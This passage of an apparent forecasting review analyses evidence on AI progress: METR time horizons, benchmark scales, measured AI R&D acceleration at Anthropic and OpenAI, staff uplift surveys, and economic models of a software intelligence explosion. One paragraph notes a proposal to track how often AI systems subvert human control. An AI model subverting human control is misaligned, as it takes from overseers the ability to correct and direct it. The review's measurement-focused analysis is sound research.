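But if horizons grow equally fast on tests and real work, a fixed gap between the two causes only a fixed delay. The next table shows how long that delay would be.

| Horizon on real work is shorter by | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18 times | 15 months | 29 months |
| 30 times | 18 months | 34 months |

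Naam argues that the gap is near the bottom of this table and getting wider. He also compares the OpenAI and Google figures that he set against *AI 2027* with METR-style horizons. For the same models at 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes.

For METR's side of this comparison, Naam used estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not horizons that METR measured. These estimates gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September. METR's 27 hours in November was a 50% horizon. Dividing it by five gives 5.4 hours at 80%, which is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The choice of method therefore explains part of the size of Naam's largest ratios, but not the whole gap.

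The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The agents can manage quite long research tasks but fail at many short ones.

Critics replied to Naam that some tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% of them to reach 50%. Impossible tasks would therefore reduce the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. Naam answered that Anthropic should publish equally detailed figures.

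The rate of growth matters more than the size of the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the index-based estimates predict. If this continues, the delay will keep growing and dates based on METR's trend will be much too early. But four months of data from one company are not enough to show that the trend is different, particularly if researchers give agents harder work as they improve.

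### Too few long tasks

METR has little evidence about long tasks, which matter most to forecasters. In January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Across all 228 tasks, 29% had estimated lengths. Agents have also become so good that they fail few of the tasks, which makes their time horizons hard to estimate. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's graph might soon be obsolete.

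The best example is Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought the year's predictions for software engineering were much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is only slightly above the original prediction. That figure comes from harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the prediction, but it still shows the danger of reading too much into one model's score.

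Errors affect the trend in time horizons less than they affect the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Including people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

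An error of 2.3-fold is about 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate it would shift the predicted date of a month-long horizon by a little over four months either way. That shift is modest for a forecast made years ahead but large for a prediction about 2027. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR had, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short, and it would have underestimated how fast horizons are growing.

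### Work that no program can score

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did not match people.

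One likely reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting something right, which is easy when a program can run the code or check the answer. It is much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's use of more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

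The failure at designing tests casts some doubt on forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Designing a useful test requires some of the same research taste as choosing a good experiment, since both require deciding what is worth finding out. Claude Opus 5 matched experts in research taste in the earlier result, but on tasks with checkable answers, so the two findings could both be right. Still, we can't tell from a score of zero how far away success is, and Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

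Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines whether AI progress was accelerating, and in which kinds of work, using four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics score, and a programming test called WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight kinds of line or curve to the early data for each measure, then checked how well each predicted the later results. They mainly compared predictions up to six months ahead.

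Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For time horizons, a straight line on this scale means steady exponential growth. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused on training models to work under those limits. The researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

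This result supports the view that progress has sped up, but not necessarily that it keeps speeding up. If two straight lines describe the trend correctly, progress sped up once, because of reasoning models. Several continuously steepening curves fitted nearly as well, and it was not possible to tell from the data which description was right. One of those curves reaches infinity at a finite date, much like the curve that the AI Futures Project prefers. The three measures that accelerated also consist largely of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI's researchers caution that work whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

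### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for. An agent's score is the proportion of its results judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

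This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond the tasks on METR's graph. In 13 months, agents went from succeeding at about 2.5% of projects to about 40%, on work that METR did not choose. But this doesn't show that they improved equally at everything, and one model accounts for much of the rise. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The rise also matters because an agent can be worthless to a client below a certain success rate. In an invented example, a freelancer charges $500 for a project, running an agent costs $20, and checking its work costs $50. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost at a 2.5% success rate is about $558, which is more than hiring the freelancer every time. At 41.3% it is about $364. The client saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 14% of the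 time, so agents could improve for a few years before they have any effect on freelancers.

But agents still fail at most of the projects. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than much of an employee's work, because the client has already decided what is needed and can give the job to a stranger. An employee may have to notice that a project is needed, persuade colleagues to help, and deal with the consequences a year later. The index tests none of this, so it is better evidence about freelancers, and about tasks firms could outsource, than about whole jobs inside a firm.

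### What one more point means

Even a perfectly realistic test might not show how fast AI is improving. Each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps like this. A higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that progress has stalled, need a scale with equal steps.

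Forecasts for the Remote Labor Index depend on the scale used to extrapolate the score. If the score gains as many percentage points over the next 13 months as it did over the last 13, it will reach 80%. If it instead repeats its gain in log-odds, the scale on which METR fits its curves, it will reach 95%. Neither scale is obviously right. The difference between 80% and 95% would matter to a client who has to check every result.

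Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* has this problem too. It combines benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks and can compare models that are too far apart for a single test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken a little over four months at the earlier rate. Epoch AI reported that the result beat the earlier trend. But a point has no meaning outside the index, so forecasters have to relate it to something else, such as revenue or the speed of research.

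Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours of human work. But Nguyen and Fithian found that equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. For AI agents, METR's tasks are about equally difficult whether they take a person 2 minutes or 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

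The horizon is useless as a measure if a task's length barely predicts its difficulty. On the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks, an agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. No office task is that short, so the success rate at a fixed length is a better measure for this kind of work.

This criticism leaves METR's past trend mostly intact. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated each agent's ability without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length, their results, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's graph. They are concerned about tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the data they analysed, where difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply. If it levels off between 27 and 167 hours, agents could reach a month-long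 horizon well before September 2027. If it rises more steeply, agents could improve as quickly as before and still take much longer to reach that horizon.

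## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

A forecast for 2027 depends more on what agents already do for the companies that build them than on test scores. Outsiders used to know little about this beyond the figures the companies chose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and OpenAI published two sets of measurements of its own research.

Lines of code and hours of agent work measure activity, labour uplift measures how much more productive AI makes researchers, and the pace of progress measures how fast models improve. A company's staff could write eight times as much code and be twice as productive while its models improve only a little faster than before.

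### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

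Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted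 the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison between companies misleading.

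A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone does not establish that progress has doubled. Including models that Anthropic used internally but never released strengthens the case, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change look more likely. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which may make the later rise look larger than it is.

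METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but this does not rule out a larger computing budget for experiments, which Tadepalli suspects. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

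The agents still mostly help people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore did not yet have a Superhuman AI Researcher in October, even if AI had made its research much faster.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks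 and forecasts.

Readers can therefore examine much more of the reasoning behind the index estimate than behind the 80% guess. The guess matters a lot to forecasters, because an acceleration that came mostly from hiring would be weak evidence about when AI will do the research.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

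Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence, and wants Congress to see the full report. That may be right, but seeing the evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Readers have some reason to trust METR on what they cannot see themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it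 could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that they automate research. METR reviewed the February 2026 report in May and thought the staff survey cited in it was little help in judging the risk, because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also disliked how Anthropic had framed the questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

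METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

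By the August report, the dispute was about a speedup close to twofold. Brinsa compares the report's public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

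The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to reaching 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one of the policy's thresholds is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its share sale in November, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

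### OpenAI's measurements

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern works under supervision, so the goal OpenAI says it has met is much less demanding than a Superhuman AI Researcher. The 2028 date is a company target, not a forecast with a stated probability.

OpenAI also reported that its research division was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure counts only how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so it doesn't show that research had become three or four times as fast. If a researcher gives the same problem to three agents for a day and uses one of the answers, that counts as three agent workdays, even if the researcher could have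 found the answer in an hour. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea also adds to the total.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives a better measure of what the agents can do. They succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models for users).

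To see what these rates could mean for a researcher's time, suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 30 hours in all. The researcher spends half an hour checking each result, then does the failed tasks from scratch.

| Tasks | Agent's success rate | Researcher's time | Uplift on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, March | 23% | 28.1 hours | 1.07x |
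| All types, October | 46% | 21.2 hours | 1.4x |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 11.3 hours | 2.7x |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 27.5 hours | 1.1x |

At the March success rate, checking the agent's work takes up most of the time it saves. By October the success rate has doubled, and the net saving is more than four times as large. This saving applies only to the tasks the researcher hands over. If those tasks make up half of the researcher's work and AI does not help with the rest, the October uplift on the whole job is about 1.2x.

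The example could understate the benefit, because researchers learn which tasks to hand over, a failed attempt may contain usable work, and agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But extra experiments help only if they are worth running and the company has enough computing power for them. Even ten well-run experiments could yield nothing useful if the idea behind them was wrong.

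OpenAI divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much researchers use agents, and the outputs include lines of code, experiments and scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of these, only the index measures whether the models have improved, because a lab could write much more code and run many more experiments without making a better model.

### How much faster do researchers think they are?

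Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys was 2x for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of 4x for Mythos Preview in April. The 12x figure from October comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

It is not clear what people mean when they answer that AI gives them a 4x uplift. Under Redwood Research's strict interpretation, Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. They would have to read, think, hold meetings and write code four times as fast. Greenblatt thought a 4x uplift in this sense was very unlikely. An engineer who thinks only of the last program they wrote with AI could easily answer 4x when the uplift on their whole job, including meetings,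 is much lower.

Records of code don't rely on people's memories, but they can overstate the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree.

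A simple economic model shows how such an argument can work. Treat research output as a product of code and everything else researchers do, with *a* as the weight on code:

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If *a* is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If *a* is one half, it gives 2.8 times as much. But if half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code has only quadrupled, and an *a* of one third gives only 1.6 times as much research.

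In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI, but said that the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. Value is the more useful measure, because people often use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Asked about specific dates, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR doubts that the true effects are this large.

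The best reason for doubt is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

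The developers thought AI gave them an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25x, but the measured figure was 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their uplift would have been 2.7x in April instead of 4x, and 8x in October instead of 12x. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with newer tools and different work, but an error of this size alone would not make a 12x uplift small.

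The trial is also weak evidence of how useful today's AI is. In early 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and the developers already knew their code so well that AI could help them less. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the new data. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speed-up. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x comes from the 4% figure.

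By then, METR could no longer get a fair sample. Some developers refused to work without AI, and others took part but withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. The true speedup is 1.33x, but if the developer withholds two-thirds of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will measure only 1.14x.

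Surveys therefore probably overestimate uplift, and the newer trial probably underestimated it. We don't understand either error well enough to correct for it. The trial also measured time spent on individual coding tasks, so it could not detect the benefit of running several agents at once while the developer did something else.

### Why 1.7x progress needs more than 1.7x labour

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues credit to AI is roughly what follows from attributing 80% of the acceleration in the index to AI:

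1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Cotra explains why making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes a labour uplift of much more than 1.7x. Progress comes from better methods and from growth in training compute, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for better methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve more than 1.7 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

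Cotra then uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important for finding better methods. If labour becomes four times as productive but computing power for experiments grows only as before, methods improve just twice as fast, because two is the square root of four. The two steps give these equations, where *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods:

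speed-up in methods = √(labour uplift)

pace of progress = (1 − *s*) + *s* × (speed-up in methods)

For example, suppose half of earlier progress came from better methods. For overall progress to reach 1.7x its earlier pace, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. That takes a labour uplift of 2.4² ≈ 5.8x. A labour uplift of 1.7x would speed up improvements in methods by only 1.3x and overall progress by 1.15x.

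| Share of earlier progress from better methods | Labour uplift needed for a 1.7x pace | Labour uplift needed for a 2x pace | Pace from a 1.7x labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9x | 4x | 1.3x |
| Two-thirds | 4.2x | 6.3x | 1.2x |
| Half | 5.8x | 9x | 1.15x |

Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 4x to 9x at the start of the acceleration. As researchers use up the easier discoveries faster, they need still more uplift to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers may now need about 10x, which is close to the 12x they reported in October. But Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain, and the polls are so informal that the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence.

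METR's uncertainty about the pace becomes much larger when converted into labour uplift. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, the simple model implies a labour uplift of 1.5x to 2.2x at the bottom of the range and 7x to 18x at the top, depending on the share that came from better methods. METR's assessment is therefore compatible with researchers being less than twice as productive or with AI having already transformed their work.

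The central estimate is still hard to reconcile with a small uplift. In the simple model, the 1.3x uplift implied by OpenAI researchers' answers would speed up progress by only 7% to 14%. The 1.3x figure understates OpenAI's total uplift, and Anthropic may be getting more from its models. But if Anthropic's uplift is close to 1.3x, either its progress has not doubled or something other than AI caused most of the speedup.

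### Better measurements

METR recommended in May that Anthropic survey more people, offer more precise answer choices and change how it frames the questions. A survey could ask about the value of a whole week's work, for example, because people asked only about speed may think of the few tasks on which AI helped most. METR also asked the company to report other evidence that could reveal an acceleration earlier.

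Epoch AI's list of research tasks could be used to follow automation in more detail than a single uplift figure allows. If a company rated the same tasks every few months, outsiders could see whether AI was taking over the choice of experiments or only running them. OpenAI's results already show how large the differences between tasks can be. The ratings are subjective, however, so they would be most useful if the same people rated the tasks each time and published examples of the work.

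Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a wider set of measures in their March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert human control. The first measure would show whether researchers were spending less time coding but much more time checking agents' work, even if the amount of code kept rising. OpenAI's November report also covers how researchers use their time, as well as the cost of agents compared with staff.

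None of these measures would show what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial could, but METR's experience suggests that good researchers will no longer agree to work without it. A company could instead give a new model to some teams a few weeks before others and compare how much useful research they produce. This would measure how much the new model added without anyone having to give up AI. It would not measure the total gain from AI, but repeating it for each new model would show whether the gains were getting larger.

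## Would faster research keep accelerating?

A company that uses AI to double its pace of progress may not be able to double it again. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, but the remaining discoveries also get harder to make. Progress keeps accelerating if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Otherwise, automating AI research causes a jump in the pace, followed by a slowdown. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people.

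### The feedback equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, which doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power. Let *R* be the research effort. Economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this, in which *k* is a constant:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless the effort increases.

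While people do the research, *R* grows mainly through hiring. If AI does all of it, a doubling of *S* lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in step with *S*:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before:

λ = 0.6, β = 0.5: 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93

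λ = 0.6, β = 0.9: 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23

The table shows both cases through ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The middle column shows steady growth for comparison.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes 6 months | 3.2 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings, if the first takes 6 months | 45 months | 60 months | 182 months |
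| All ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month | 7.5 months | 10 months | 30 months |

In the first case, progress accelerates for ever but takes almost four years to double in speed. The starting speed can matter more than whether progress accelerates. If automation suddenly gives a company far more researchers than it has ever employed, software's first doubling might take a month, and software could then improve 1,000-fold in two and a half years even as progress slowed. A forecast of superintelligence soon after automated research therefore doesn't require λ to exceed β.

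The equation also describes a situation that does not exist yet. METR found that Anthropic's agents still mostly help people, so research effort there does not rise in proportion to improvements in the software.

### Estimates from past progress

Past progress reveals the ratio of λ to β. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so:

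λ ÷ β = growth rate of *S* ÷ growth rate of *R*

A ratio above one means fully automated research would accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of one.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have made the best-known case that a software-only acceleration is plausible. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, as in the first worked case. Ege Erdil and colleagues have made their own estimates, as have Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects these figures and adds a new one.

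| Estimate | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Progress in several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models |

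Most of the central values are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The evidence therefore fits Davidson's view that an acceleration is plausible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. If an acceleration happens, it could be fast; according to Lifland and colleagues, Davidson's simple model then reaches superintelligence in about a year.

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers disagree about how fast software has been improving. Published figures for language models range from about 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs tripled each year, these figures would give ratios of 0.4 and 2.1.

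The feedback equation also assumes that more researchers can always make up for less ability. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more of the research tasks (capability) and needs less computing power for the tasks it already does (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

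Each condition has its own ratio, and both must exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons and task lengths. These imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The capability estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which is doubtful for work that depends on judgement.

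Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample the range of published evidence. It is more useful to compare the simulations by how fast efficiency improved. An explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much each improvement in AI helps research now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if staff were right that AI made them four times as productive, the gain would be only about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham's team concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to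 sustain acceleration but was probably getting stronger.

Later figures can support either side. Uplift, as reported by Anthropic's staff, tripled between April and October. If the company's best model gained seven points on the index in those six months, which is roughly the long-run trend, uplift rose by 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. But the threshold applies to research output, which rose by only 8% per point under the square-root rule in Cotra's model. A larger rise in the index would lower both figures.

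### The limit set by computing power

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for running themselves. Economists model two such inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on computing power for experiments, *C*, and labour, *L*, it is:

research effort = (½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

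If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes:

research effort = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ *C* + ½ ÷ *L*)

If both inputs start at 1, research effort is also 1. If only labour then increases, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at ½, so effort can never exceed 2. The next table compares this with higher elasticities.

| Labour, with computing power fixed | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
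|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

An elasticity σ below one always puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. At 0.8 it is 16 times the original effort, which would leave room for a long burst of progress. When σ is exactly one there is no ceiling, but fixed computing power still weakens the feedback. With equal weights, research effort rises only as the square root of the number of AI researchers, so λ must be more than twice β for each doubling to be faster than the last. In the first worked case λ is too low, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last instead of 0.93 times.

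Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if λ exceeded β.

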